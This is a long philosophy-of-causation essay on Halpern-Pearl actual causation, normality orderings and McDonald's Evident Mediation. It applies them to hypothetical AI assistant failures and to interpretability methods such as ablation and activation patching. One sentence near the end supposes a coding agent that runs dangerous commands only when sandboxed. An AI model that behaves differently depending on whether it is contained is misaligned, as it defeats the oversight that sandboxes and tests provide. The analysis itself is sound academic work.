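We can easily choose the wrong extra variable. Suppose we replace SH and BH with a single variable, H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This model correctly describes what happened, but it cannot represent both rocks hitting or neither hitting. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that in this model the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency, so the definition fails to identify her throw as the cause.

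A variable's values can also be too coarse. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers always obey the higher rank if orders conflict. If each officer can only order a march or stay silent, the equation is again a maximum and doesn't represent the major's priority. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value, for any other order, so that the model can represent what the soldiers do in a conflict. Testers could similarly miss that a language model puts its operator's instructions above its user's if they only try cases in which the instructions agree. Even after the testers discover the priority, they might disagree about what caused the model's response. Hitchcock regards the two orders as overdetermining the march, whereas Schaffer treats the case as preemption.

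Hitchcock also uses the fast and slow poisons to raise a subtler difficulty. We could add a variable P for the bodily processes that the slow poison sets off shortly before death. In the actual case P = 0, because the victim was already dead. To show that the fast poison was the cause, we remove it, hold P at 0, and conclude that the victim would have lived. But P = 0 can describe either a healthy person or a corpse, and only a healthy person would be alive at two o'clock. Hitchcock does not consider this objection decisive, but it is a useful warning when adding an internal variable to a model of a neural network, since a pattern of activations may be off because nothing triggered it or because something else suppressed it.

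Sometimes a more detailed description of the output is enough. Suppose an assistant searches the web to find out when a company was founded, retrieves two passages that give the wrong year, and repeats the error. Tests show that either passage alone produces a wrong answer, and that the assistant answers correctly with neither. If both passages give the year as 1987, the output doesn't show whether the assistant drew on both or copied one and ignored the other. But if the first gives 1987 and the second 1989, the answer "1987" helps identify the cause, as the side on which the bullet entered does. Removing the first passage changes the answer to "1989", so the first passage is a but-for cause of the answer "1987".

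However, when the outcome is described in more detail, factors that only affected *how* the failure happened also pass the but-for test. In another of Hitchcock's cases, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote that is too weak to save the victim but makes the death painless. The antidote passes the test for a painless death, but we wouldn't say it killed the victim. Similarly, an instruction to answer in one word would pass the test for "a one-word wrong answer" without causing the error.

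### An antidote to no poison

So far, the remedy has been to find the missing detail. A case in Hiddleston's *Causal powers* (2005) suggests that this may not be enough. An assassin plans to poison someone's coffee but decides against it at the last minute. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee that would have neutralised any poison. The intended victim drinks the coffee and survives.

Few people would say that the antidote caused the survival. As Hitchcock puts it, the victim's life "was never at risk in the first place." But the case has the same mathematical form as two rocks shattering a window together.

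Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds antidote, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so D = A(1 − B). The actual values are A = 0, B = 1 and D = 0. We can describe the same events with different labels. Let X = 1 − A, Y = B and Z = 1 − D, so X is 1 if the assassin refrains and Z is 1 if the victim survives. Then Z = 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y). This is 0 only when X and Y are both 0, so Z = max(X, Y). The actual values are X = Y = 1.

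In the window example, let X be Suzy's throw, Y be Billy's throw and Z be the shattering. If both rocks arrive at the same time, we again have Z = max(X, Y) and X = Y = 1. Billy's throw therefore has the same role in this model as the antidote has in the other.

A rule that uses only the equations and the values gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

| Rule | Billy's throw | The antidote |
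|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Common judgement | Cause | Not a cause |

No improvement to AC2 could produce the last row, because AC2 refers only to equations and values. A rule could treat 0 and 1 differently, for instance by taking 0 to mean that nothing happened. But we choose the labels, so such a rule would rely on our view of which value is normal, which is not in the equations.

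The relevant difference between the two cases seems to be that there was no poison for the antidote to act on, whereas Billy's rock did hit the glass. The three variables do not represent either fact. We also can't explain why the antidote was not a cause by saying that the victim would have survived without it, because the window would also have shattered without Billy's throw.

In 2007, Hitchcock presented Hiddleston's case as a counterexample to the Halpern-Pearl definition and to his own earlier theory. That year, the philosopher Ned Hall published a case of the same form, along with a critique of structural equations and a new theory of causation. In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2009), Hitchcock replied with counterexamples to Hall's theory. Halpern and Hitchcock then pointed out that the antidote case has the same equations as the forest fire, and concluded that "there must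 be more to causality than just the structural equations."

McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, calls this the problem of structural isomorphs. Structural isomorphs are two situations that the same equations and values describe correctly, but in which people judge different things to be causes. The description is correct if the variables have the right values and everything the equations imply about what would have happened is true. Both models also follow the usual rules for variables, which say that each variable's values must be mutually exclusive and cover all the relevant possibilities, and that different variables must stand for distinct events.

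### Two different gaps

The bottle and the antidote show two ways in which a correct causal model can fail to settle the cause. In the bottle example, the model is too coarse to include the mechanism. Someone who knew only that both children threw and that the bottle broke would be missing a fact about the world, whose rock hit it, which a slow-motion video would show. The same is true of the two banks and of the two passages that both give 1987. Halpern and Pearl accept that something may be a cause in one model and not in another. They argue that people should debate which model represents the situation better, as lawyers already do.

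In the antidote case, the same equation has two interpretations. Even if we know the whole story, including that there was no poison, the numbers will still match those for the window. The rule has no way to use something we already know about what the variables stand for. Some philosophers would add a standard of what is normal. McDonald would instead require models to include certain intermediate variables, which would make the antidote another case of missing detail.

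The two AI assistants' failures have the same form as these two stories. For the wrong founding date, X and Y are the presence of each passage and Z is the error. For the missed emergency, X is again the silent alarm, Y is the instruction and Z is the failure to escalate. Both failures fit Z = max(X, Y) with X = Y = 1. If the network used both passages, they are like two rocks hitting a window, and we would naturally call both causes.

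The missed emergency looks more like the antidote case. Suppose the instruction works by blocking the alarm's signal before it reaches the output. That evening there was no signal to block, just as there was no poison to neutralise. The silent alarm then seems to be the cause, and the instruction, a safeguard against disturbing the nurses, seems to have had no effect. This would favour the hospital, which wrote the instruction, over the developer, which trained the alarm.

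But the comparison depends on how the network works. If it processes the instruction first and never uses the alarm's signal when the instruction is present, then the instruction preempted the alarm and the blame shifts to the hospital. Both mechanisms give Z = max(X, Y), so the investigators would have to look inside the network to choose between them. Even if they found that the instruction blocks the signal, a rule that used only X, Y, Z and their equation would still have to treat the instruction as it treats the second passage. The investigators would need a further principle to shift the blame to the hospital.

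### Are the intuitions mistaken?

Either our intuition that the two cases have different causal structures is mistaken, and the rule is right to treat them alike, or the model is unsuitable for at least one of them. McDonald, who sets out this choice, says that philosophers writing about the problem have uniformly concluded that the model is at fault.

The case for doubting the intuition is stronger than this suggests. Hitchcock suspects that several conflicting considerations shape our judgements about particular causes, and that no single coherent concept lies behind them. Even in the overdetermination case, where most people call each of the two assassins a cause, the philosopher David Lewis said he had no clear intuition.

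Moral and social rules also affect what people call a cause. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) discusses a case in which a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens, and an outcome depends equally on both of them. People are more inclined to blame the professor, who was breaking a rule. Since the rule affects their judgment, they may be judging blame rather than causation. On this view, the equation already contains all the causal facts, and an engineer who wants to prevent the next failure can ignore everything else.

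Hitchcock says a theory should at least explain why we are more strongly inclined to deny causation in the antidote case than in the case of the two assassins. It does not have to declare either intuition correct. A rule that gives both cases the same verdict cannot explain this difference on its own.

Giving both cases the same verdict also has awkward consequences. If neither factor is a cause, then neither child broke the window, and if both are, idle safeguards count as causes of ordinary events. Suppose a company sells a filter that blocks harmful replies from a chatbot. Let X = 1 if the chatbot writes a harmless reply, Y = 1 if the filter is running, and Z = 1 if the user sees nothing harmful. Then Z = max(X, Y), and in an ordinary conversation X = Y = 1. By the 2005 definition, the filter is a cause of the user's safety in every such conversation, even though it had nothing to block.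 An engineer deciding whether to keep the filter can accept that verdict, because the equation correctly predicts what would happen without the filter. But the company could use the same verdict to claim credit for millions of safe conversations, and a customer who wanted to know how many harmful replies the filter had stopped would be right to object.

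## What would break the tie: a standard of normality or a fuller model?

A rule that uses only the equation Z = max(X, Y) and the values X = Y = 1 must treat an antidote that met no poison the same way as a rock that broke a window. Philosophers have tried two main ways to distinguish these cases. Ned Hall, Joseph Halpern, Christopher Hitchcock, Peter Menzies and Dmitri Gallow add information about which states are normal. Thomas Blanchard, Jonathan Schaffer and McDonald add variables to the model. The two approaches can disagree about what caused the missed emergency at the hospital.

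### Counting only normal alternatives

When people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to change whatever was unusual about it. For example, they picture the drunk driver sober rather than the road missing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller made this observation, and Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) build it into the definition of an actual cause in *Graded Causation and Defaults*.

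A *world* is an assignment of values to the model's variables. A normality ordering ranks some worlds as at least as normal as others, and it can leave two worlds incomparable, which is different from ranking them equal. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition already requires a contingency under which the outcome depends on the candidate cause. A *witness* is the world that results when we impose that contingency and change the candidate, and the outcome disappears. Under the new definition, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world.

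Halpern and Hitchcock rank worlds by comparing them one variable at a time. One world is more normal than another if it has more typical values for some variables and less typical values for none. If each world is more typical on some variable, the two are incomparable, unless there is a reason to give one of the differences more weight.

Children don't typically throw rocks at windows. The witness for either throw is the world in which nobody throws and the window survives. That world is more typical than the actual one on both counts, so both throws are causes.

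In the other story, coffee typically contains neither poison nor antidote, but the actual coffee contained only antidote. The witness for the antidote is a world in which the coffee contains only poison and the victim dies. That world is less typical than the actual one because it has poison and more typical because it lacks antidote, so the two are incomparable and the witness doesn't count. The antidote is therefore not a cause of the survival, and neither is the assassin's change of heart, which has the same witness. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive, and it is easy to agree because nobody was ever in danger.

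Other versions use normality differently. Menzies lets it affect which counterfactuals are true, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock keep it separate from the equations so that experiments can still test the equations. Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, suggests that a cause is something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes the list of default and deviant values one of the five components of a causal model.

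Some readers of Halpern and Hitchcock objected that assassins typically poison drinks, which would make this assassin's restraint unusual. A world with poison and no antidote would then be more typical than the actual one in both respects, and the antidote would count as a cause after all. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that poisoning is morally wrong and unusual from the victim's perspective. That is true, but it means that whether the antidote is a cause depends on whose perspective we use to judge what is normal.

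### Normal in which sense?

For the missed emergency, the same world is the witness for both the silent alarm and the instruction. In that world, the alarm sounds, the instruction is absent and the assistant escalates the message. The ordering can therefore only make both factors causes or neither in the three-variable model.

Which of these we get depends on what "normal" means. Suppose the alarm sounds for nearly all emergencies, the hospital gives the instruction on most evenings, and the developer designed the assistant to follow that instruction whenever the nurses are overloaded. Suppose also that no hospital should keep its nurses from learning of a heart attack.

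| Standard of normality | Silent alarm | Instruction | Which are causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Abnormal | Normal | Neither |
| What the designers intended | Abnormal | Normal | Neither |
| What ought to happen | Abnormal | Abnormal | Both |

By the first two standards, the witness is more normal than the actual evening with respect to the alarm but less normal with respect to the instruction, so it doesn't count. If the hospital had given the instruction that evening for the first time, the first row would change to "both". The hospital and the developer would presumably argue for the standards that clear them, and the patient's family for the third.

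"Neither" is much harder to accept here than for the coffee, because this patient was in danger and did not get help. It is also the conclusion that made the but-for test look inadequate. We could avoid it by deciding that an alarm staying silent during a heart attack is abnormal enough to outweigh everything else, but then the witness would count for the instruction too.

The ordering is more useful when a failure needed both factors, because each factor then has its own witness. In the story of the professor and the administrative assistant, a receptionist was left without a pen only because both of them took one. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser asked people how far they agreed that each had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The professor, who was breaking a rule, scored 2.2 and the assistant −1.2. In a later study with a scale from 1 to 7, the assistant's score rose from 2.51 to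 3.53 when the story allowed professors to take pens as well, even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions.

Halpern and Hitchcock take such results as support, since their definition predicts that people compare candidate causes by how normal the alternatives are. McDonald takes them as a reason to look for an alternative to normality, because if department rules about pens help determine what caused what, causation is not independent of our minds. A complete theory would also have to say which norms count and how to weigh them when they conflict, which Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open.

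They reply that the equations are objective, but that we shouldn't expect actual causation to be. On their view, we single out one factor as the cause in a further step, after the event and often to assign responsibility. They add that a choice of norms is open to rational criticism, and that a lawyer would have to defend hers in court. This is a reasonable account of legal practice, but it offers little to an engineer who wants to know whether the alarm or the instruction produced the failure, because no choice of norms distinguishes the two in the three-variable model.

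### Adding what the model left out

Blanchard and Schaffer argued in 2017 that the three-variable model of the antidote is impoverished. They require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation, which here means adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the same remedy in a footnote and call it "arguably preferable" to their own use of normality.

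It is hard to say what makes structure essential. If structure counts as essential whenever including it gives the verdict we expected, the requirement explains nothing. McDonald replaces that requirement with a condition that refers to the equations.

A variable M mediates between X and Z if X appears in the equation for M and M appears in the equation for Z. M is a **full mediator** if adding it removes X from the equation for Z. Suppose only Suzy throws a rock, so Z = X. If we add M for her rock hitting the window, the equations become M = X and Z = M, because her throw (X) affects the window (Z) only through the hit (M). M is a **partial mediator** if X stays in the equation for Z alongside M, which happens when X also affects Z by a route that bypasses M.

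Neutralisation partly mediates the poison's effect on the victim's survival. Whether neutralisation happens depends on whether there is poison, but poison also threatens the victim directly, so the equation for survival needs both variables.

We can safely leave out full mediators, and we have to, because countless events lie between a throw and a breakage. Leaving out a partial mediator is more serious, because the outcome may depend on a factor only while the mediator keeps its actual value, and a model without the mediator can't represent that dependence. McDonald's condition, Evident Mediation, therefore requires a model to include every event that would be a partial mediator between any two of its variables, as long as the model stays accurate when we add the event.

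The condition also helps in cases without antidotes. In the story of the two rocks that arrive one after the other, it requires a variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle but not one for Suzy's, which would be a full mediator. Or suppose Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. In a model with just Suzy's throw and the bottle, the bottle breaks whatever she does, so her throw seems irrelevant. Billy's throw is a partial mediator, because it depends on hers and she can also break the bottle without it. If we include it and hold it at its actual value of 0, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause.

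When both rocks hit a window together, there is no such event to add, and both throws remain causes. A variable for "Billy throws and Suzy doesn't" would have the equation of a partial mediator, but it only redescribes the two throws, and the usual rules require different variables to stand for distinct events.

### The missed emergency with a fourth variable

Suppose the investigators discover that the instruction works by blocking the alarm's signal. Let N be 1 if the alarm was raised and suppressed. As before, X = 1 means that the alarm was silent, Y = 1 that the instruction was present and Z = 1 that the assistant failed to escalate. The equations are:

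- N = min(1 − X, Y)
- Z = max(X, N)

N is 1 only if the alarm sounds and the instruction is present. The assistant fails to escalate if the alarm is silent or if the instruction suppresses it.

| Situation | X | Y | N | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened that evening | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm switched on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instruction removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
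| Alarm switched on, N held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows match the old equation, Z = max(X, Y), so switching on the alarm or removing the instruction still does not prevent the failure. The last row is new because the old model had no N to hold fixed.

To test the silent alarm under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, we hold N at its actual value of 0 and switch the alarm on. Then Z = max(0, 0) = 0 and the assistant escalates, so the silent alarm is a cause. Nothing suppressed an alarm that evening, and if that had stayed true and the alarm had sounded, the message would have reached a nurse.

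If we remove the instruction, the alarm is still silent, so X = 1 and Z = 1 whatever the value of N. Freezing variables doesn't change this, so the instruction is not a cause. It is not part of a cause either. Changing the alarm and the instruction together prevents the failure, but so does changing the alarm alone with N frozen, and the definition rules out causes with unnecessary parts.

The 2005 version gives the same result in a different way. It lets us switch the alarm on to give the instruction something to suppress, and the failure then depends on the instruction. But the failure must also persist when we keep the instruction and return N to its actual value of 0. The instruction fails this test, because Z = max(0, 0) = 0 and the failure disappears. McDonald applies an older definition of Hitchcock's to the same equations and gets the same verdicts.

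All this assumes that the instruction blocks a signal. If the network processes the instruction first and checks the alarm only if there is no instruction, the partial mediator is a different event. Let C be 1 if the assistant checked the alarm and found it silent. Then C = min(X, 1 − Y) and Z = max(Y, C). This model also matches Z = max(X, Y) for every combination of alarm and instruction, but it reverses the causal roles. Holding C at 0 and removing the instruction gives Z = 0, so the instruction is the cause and the silent alarm is not. Evident Mediation doesn't settle which mechanism the network uses, but it identifies what investigators need to look for inside it.

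The equations with N also deal with the company that claimed credit for every safe conversation its chatbot filter monitored. N is 1 when the filter blocks a harmful reply. In an ordinary conversation there is nothing to block, so N is 0 and the filter is not a cause of the user's safety. When the chatbot writes something harmful, removing the filter would let it through, so the filter is a but-for cause. McDonald draws the same distinction between a neighbourhood patrol that stops a burglary and one that walks around on a quiet night.

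### Finding the cause and finding a repair

We can call the silent alarm *the* cause even though switching it on would not have helped the patient. We find the cause by holding N at the value it had that evening, but to find out what a repair would have done, we have to let N respond. Once the alarm works, the instruction has a signal to suppress, so N becomes 1 and the message still doesn't get through.

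A sufficient repair is a change that prevents the failure when everything else is free to respond. If the hospital and the developer can change only the alarm and the instruction, they have to change both. The cruder, three-variable model is a better guide to this repair, because under the 2015 definition the cause in that model is the alarm and the instruction together. Adding N improves the account of what happened that evening, but the cause then no longer matches the repair.

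A repair can work without undoing any cause. A separate program that forwarded every message mentioning chest pain to a nurse would have saved the patient, and neither model has a variable for that program.

Hitchcock and Knobe, cited by Halpern and Hitchcock, argue that we single out actual causes to identify suitable targets for correction. That is plausible when one correction is enough. Here, a developer who corrected only the named cause would see the same failure the next time the hospital gave the instruction. The instruction would then be a but-for cause, because without it the alarm would have sounded and N would be 1. An incident report should therefore state separately what produced the failure and what would have prevented it.

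### Can anyone list all the mediators?

McDonald argues that Evident Mediation doesn't require a variable for everything that could stop a billiard ball from going into the pocket, such as something blocking it or the ball exploding or dissolving. If there is nothing on the table that could block the ball, then whether something blocks it doesn't depend on the shot, so the absence of a block is not a mediator. It becomes one only if the model already has a variable for a possible obstacle. So what we must include depends on what we have already included, and adding one variable can create a need for another.

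This reply works less well for neural networks. In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total that also carries earlier results past the layer. Many activations therefore have a route around them, which makes them partial mediators. Taken literally, Evident Mediation could require an investigator to keep adding activations until the small causal model became the full computation again. A workable version would need a way to decide which partial mediators are too minor to matter.

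We also need a way to tell whether a variable is missing. McDonald suggests checking for an obvious omission and whether the model's verdicts match our intuitions, but concedes that this is not ideal. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can say that the model must have left out a variable, though McDonald would put the burden on them to identify it. Intuition is a usable check in the poisoned coffee case, but nobody has reliable intuitions about which activation in a network produced an output, so investigators there can only search for missing variables.

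A model's verdict may change when we add variables. Blanchard and Schaffer also want stability, meaning that adding variables should not overturn a model's verdicts. McDonald suspects that Evident Mediation makes this requirement unnecessary but leaves the full argument for another time. Gallow proves that his theory's verdicts survive when we remove an inessential variable.

In the triage case, adding N changed the 2005 verdict from "both" to "the alarm alone", and another variable could change it back. Suppose the instruction also puts the assistant into a mode in which it only drafts polite replies. Let R = Y represent this mode, so that Z = max(X, N, R). Both factors are then causes again, because the instruction would have produced the failure through R without suppressing anything. But when R is active, the model without R wrongly predicts that the assistant will escalate if we switch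 the alarm on and hold N at 0. Investigators who run that test can discover the second route before they blame the developer.

A fuller model doesn't resolve every disputed case. Suppose a bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into a king's coffee. An assassin ordered to poison the king, but who doesn't want to kill him, sees this and adds poison only because it is now safe. Some philosophers deny that the antidote caused the king's survival, since the only threat it removed was one it had created. Adding a variable for neutralisation doesn't change the model's verdict that the antidote was a cause, because if the poison is held fixed, the king would have died without the antidote. McDonald is inclined to accept this verdict, but grants that theories with a standard of normality have an advantage for anyone who isn't inclined to accept it. The same question arises about whether a sandbox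 prevented any damage when a coding agent runs dangerous commands only when it is in the sandbox.

### Does a fuller model make causation objective?

Evident Mediation was meant to avoid making causation depend on our norms. McDonald (2022), who proposed it, has since argued in *Actual Causation* that causation still depends on something besides the situation, because a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities.

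McDonald's survey *Causal Models and Metaphysics* illustrates this with a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track, when the left-hand track would also have taken it to the station. If there can be only one train, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" exclude each other, so they cannot be separate variables, and the lever is not a cause of the arrival. If there could have been a second train, they can be separate variables. We can then hold the left track empty while we flip the lever, and because no train arrives, the lever is a cause. A system that sends each request to one of two identical networks would raise the same problem if both would have made the same mistake.

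One response is to allow only serious possibilities into a model, which would explain why the Queen's failure to water your plants did not cause them to die. But McDonald points out that if *we* decide which possibilities are serious, then what caused what is partly up to us, even if the underlying causal structure isn't. Halpern and Hitchcock say something similar about norms. The fuller model still leaves less to choose, because once the investigators have agreed on what could have happened, they can look and see whether the instruction suppressed a signal.

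In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) concludes more sceptically that structural equations are useful for representing causal structure but can't supply a complete theory of what caused what. He complains that normality orderings are unclear, face counterexamples, and predict conflicting intuitions in cases where our judgements are firm. Hall had similar doubts about the equations themselves, which he regarded as tools for describing a causal situation we already understand.

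That doubt applies to fuller models as well. We added N to the triage model because we supposed that the instruction blocks the alarm's signal, and the definition then returned a verdict that this supposition had already suggested. McDonald similarly suggests that the models philosophers find natural may seem natural only because they capture what we already know about the case. Philosophers also have not agreed on which definition to apply to these models. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther treat Gallow's theory as the strongest competitor to their own and argue that theirs fits our causal judgements better.

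The hospital could accept Nappo's conclusion. Investigators who had established the equations for N and Z would know that no alarm was suppressed that evening, and could predict what any change to the alarm or the instruction would have done. They would lack only an agreed formula for deciding from those facts what counts as a cause. A court might still need that formula, but the engineers could start repairs without it.

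## What does intervening inside the network add?

Two mechanisms fit the results of every test of the triage assistant's inputs and outputs. In one, the operator's instruction blocks the alarm's signal, and the silent alarm caused the missed emergency. In the other, the network checks the alarm only when there is no instruction, and the instruction caused it. Investigators who have the network's weights can try to find out which mechanism it uses by changing activations partway through a run and seeing how the output changes.

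Activations are mediators because they lie on the paths from the input to the output. To intervene on one, investigators run the network up to that point, overwrite the activation, and let the later layers compute as usual. Choosing the new value is the hard part, because an activation is a number or a list of numbers with no obvious "off" value.

### Choosing the replacement value

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers disable part of a network and see what the network can no longer do. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to the study of brain lesions. In practice, researchers have to replace the missing activation with something, and the main methods differ in what they use.

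| Method | Replacement value | What a changed output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output depends on this activation not being 0 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over other inputs | The output depends on how this activation differs from its average |
| Resampling | Its value on another input, often a random one | The output depends on something in this activation that varies between inputs |
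| Activation patching | Its value on an input chosen for comparison | The difference between the two activations is enough to change this output |

Millière and Buckner illustrate patching with a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers save the activations from that run, then run the model on "The capital of Germany is" and replace one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Berlin", that component's saved activation was enough to change the answer.

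Setting an activation to zero is often a poor way to simulate its absence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled unless the activation is 0 by default. Replacing activations with their averages can also create unnatural values. For example, if the activations of two neurons always form a point on a circle, their average can be the centre, which no input produces.

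*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacement values on one scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two inputs, and Δ the second activation minus the first. Replacing the first activation with a value v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. The dose is +1 if we leave the activation unchanged, 0 if we replace it with the midpoint, and −1 if we replace it with the activation from the other input.

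Suppose a neuron in the triage assistant's alarm has an activation of 11 for emergencies that the assistant recognises and 9 for other messages. Replacing 11 with 9 gives a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to 0, called zero ablation, does more than switch the alarm off, because it gives a dose of 2(10 − 0)/(−2) = −10, far outside the range that occurs in ordinary use. For a neuron whose two values were 1 and −1, zero ablation would give a dose of 0. The strength of the same procedure can therefore range from mild to extreme depending on the neuron, and the experimenter doesn't control it.

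### What a single patch can show

If patching one part of a network changes the output, then changing that part was sufficient for the effect. As Joshi and colleagues stressed in their refusal example, this does not show that the part is *the* mechanism. The network might produce the same behaviour without it, and changing some other part might have the same effect.

The parts a test can find also depend on the run it starts from. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND gates, which need all their inputs, from OR gates, which need only one. In noising, researchers start from a run that shows the behaviour and disrupt one part at a time. This finds every input to an AND gate, because losing any of them stops the behaviour, but it can miss the inputs to an OR gate. In denoising, they start from a run without the behaviour and restore one part at a time.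 This finds the inputs to an OR gate but can miss those to an AND gate.

Either factor alone is enough to make the assistant miss the emergency (an OR gate), so undoing only one of them in the failed run does not prevent the failure. Investigators can instead start from an emergency that the assistant escalated. If they either silence the alarm or add the instruction, the assistant no longer escalates it. This shows that each factor can cause the failure, but not which of them did so for this patient.

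### Patching in the alarm

To find that out, investigators can save the alarm's activations from a message that the assistant recognised as an emergency, preferably one worded much like this patient's. They then rerun the patient's message with those activations patched in, once without the instruction and once with it.

| Without the instruction | With the instruction | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
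| Escalates | Does not escalate | The alarm works for this message, and the instruction overrides it |
| Escalates | Escalates | The instruction acts before the patched activations, perhaps by silencing the alarm |
| Does not escalate | Does not escalate | These activations are not the alarm, or are only part of it |
| Does not escalate | Escalates | The patch has disturbed something else, or the causal model is wrong |

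If the assistant escalates in both runs, the investigators have to revise their causal model, in which the alarm does not depend on the instruction. They should rerun the original message without the instruction or any patch, and check whether the alarm sounds. If it does and the assistant escalates, the instruction was a but-for cause of the failure.

If the assistant escalates only when the instruction is absent, the result is consistent with the rule Z = max(X, Y). But both mechanisms predict this result, so the investigators need two further tests.

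To test whether the instruction blocks the signal, investigators look for activations that change only when both the alarm sounds and the instruction is present. These are candidates for N, the variable for a suppressed alarm. The investigators keep the instruction, patch in the alarm, and return the candidate activations to their values from the evening of the failure. If the assistant then escalates, suppression alone would have stopped a working alarm from triggering escalation, and the silent alarm was the cause.

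To test whether the network skips the alarm when it sees the instruction, investigators look for activations that change only when the alarm is silent and the instruction is absent. These are candidates for C, the variable for checking the alarm and finding it silent. The investigators then remove the instruction, leave the alarm silent, and set these activations to the values they had that evening. If the assistant escalates, the instruction was the cause.

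Escalation in either test would be hard to explain away, because the restored activations come from the failed run itself, in which the alarm was silent and the instruction was present. A failure to escalate would be much weaker evidence, because the instruction might block the alarm by shrinking its signal in the activations that carry it. Restoring those activations to their values from the failed run would then silence the alarm again, and the assistant would fail to escalate even though the blocking explanation was correct.

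### Why was the alarm silent?

If the silent alarm was the cause, the assistant's developer will want to know what kept it silent. The developer can't learn this from the assistant's reply, because with the instruction present, the assistant fails to escalate whether or not a change in an earlier layer turns the alarm on.

Mueller describes a general problem with tracing causes through a network. One activation may strongly affect a second, and the second may affect the output, while changing the first has no effect on the output. In a standard philosophical example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. In such cases, a search that keeps only the parts of a network with a measurable effect on the output will leave out the parts that explain how the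 second activation arose.

Mueller addresses this by measuring the effect on the intermediate activation. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helps it continue numbered lists, but their method did not show how the model computes this feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's own activation as the outcome. This revealed a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences. The triage investigators could likewise measure effects on the alarm's activation to find out which words in the message failed to set it off.

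### Are counterfactual claims verifiable?

These tests are meant to show what the assistant would have done with this message if some of its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about this largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, such as examples in which only one known concept changes. They think patching usually supports only claims about the effects of interventions.

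Joshi and colleagues base their argument on Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". *Abduction* uses the observed run to infer the hidden factors behind its result. *Action* sets the layer-5 activations to their new values. *Prediction* computes the output with the hidden factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs the action but lacks the structural causal model needed for the other two steps.

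A network whose weights we have contains no hidden factors. Ahmad and colleagues treat a run of the network as a deterministic structural causal model in which the prompt is the only outside variable. Once the prompt and any random seed are fixed, there is nothing left to infer by abduction, and we can carry out the prediction step by rerunning the later layers. Mueller, a co-author of Joshi and colleagues' paper, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks.

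So the claim is false for raw activations, such as those of layer 5. Joshi and colleagues are right that an *average* effect over many prompts doesn't establish what would have happened on any one of them, but the remedy is to rerun that prompt.

A claim about a concept goes much further than a claim about activations. The activations for "Colosseum" may carry information about its age, shape and name as well as its city. If patching them in produces "Rome", we know what those activations do in this run, but not whether the model would have said "Rome" if *only* its information about the location had been different. To find out, we have to decide which part of the activations represents location and what value it should take. Researchers call this assignment of activations to concepts an alignment map, and it needs evidence of its own.

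Millière and Buckner list three conditions that an activation pattern must meet to represent something, according to mainstream philosophical theories. It must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and be able to misrepresent the thing. Patching mostly provides evidence about influence. The dispute in the triage case is about error, because the hospital says the alarm did not activate during a real emergency. But if the pattern only detects the phrase "chest pain", and this patient wrote "pressure on my chest", then the pattern correctly registered that the phrase was absent, and the assistant never had a general alarm. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need messages in which the wording and the emergency vary separately, the kind of supervision Joshi and colleagues ask for.

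### When another part takes over

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, removing one part at a time can miss causes when an effect is overdetermined, as with the two assassins. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum. Removing either makes little difference because the other is still there, so a search that ablates one neuron at a time may miss both.

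Preemption also occurs in networks. Some components contribute little until researchers remove another component, and then take over its role. Researchers call this self-repair or the Hydra effect. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the active component and miss only its backup. That seems too optimistic, because if the backup is good, removing the active component barely changes the output, and the search could miss both.

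The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers measure its preference by the margin, the logit (raw score) for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, help produce the correct name and are called name movers.

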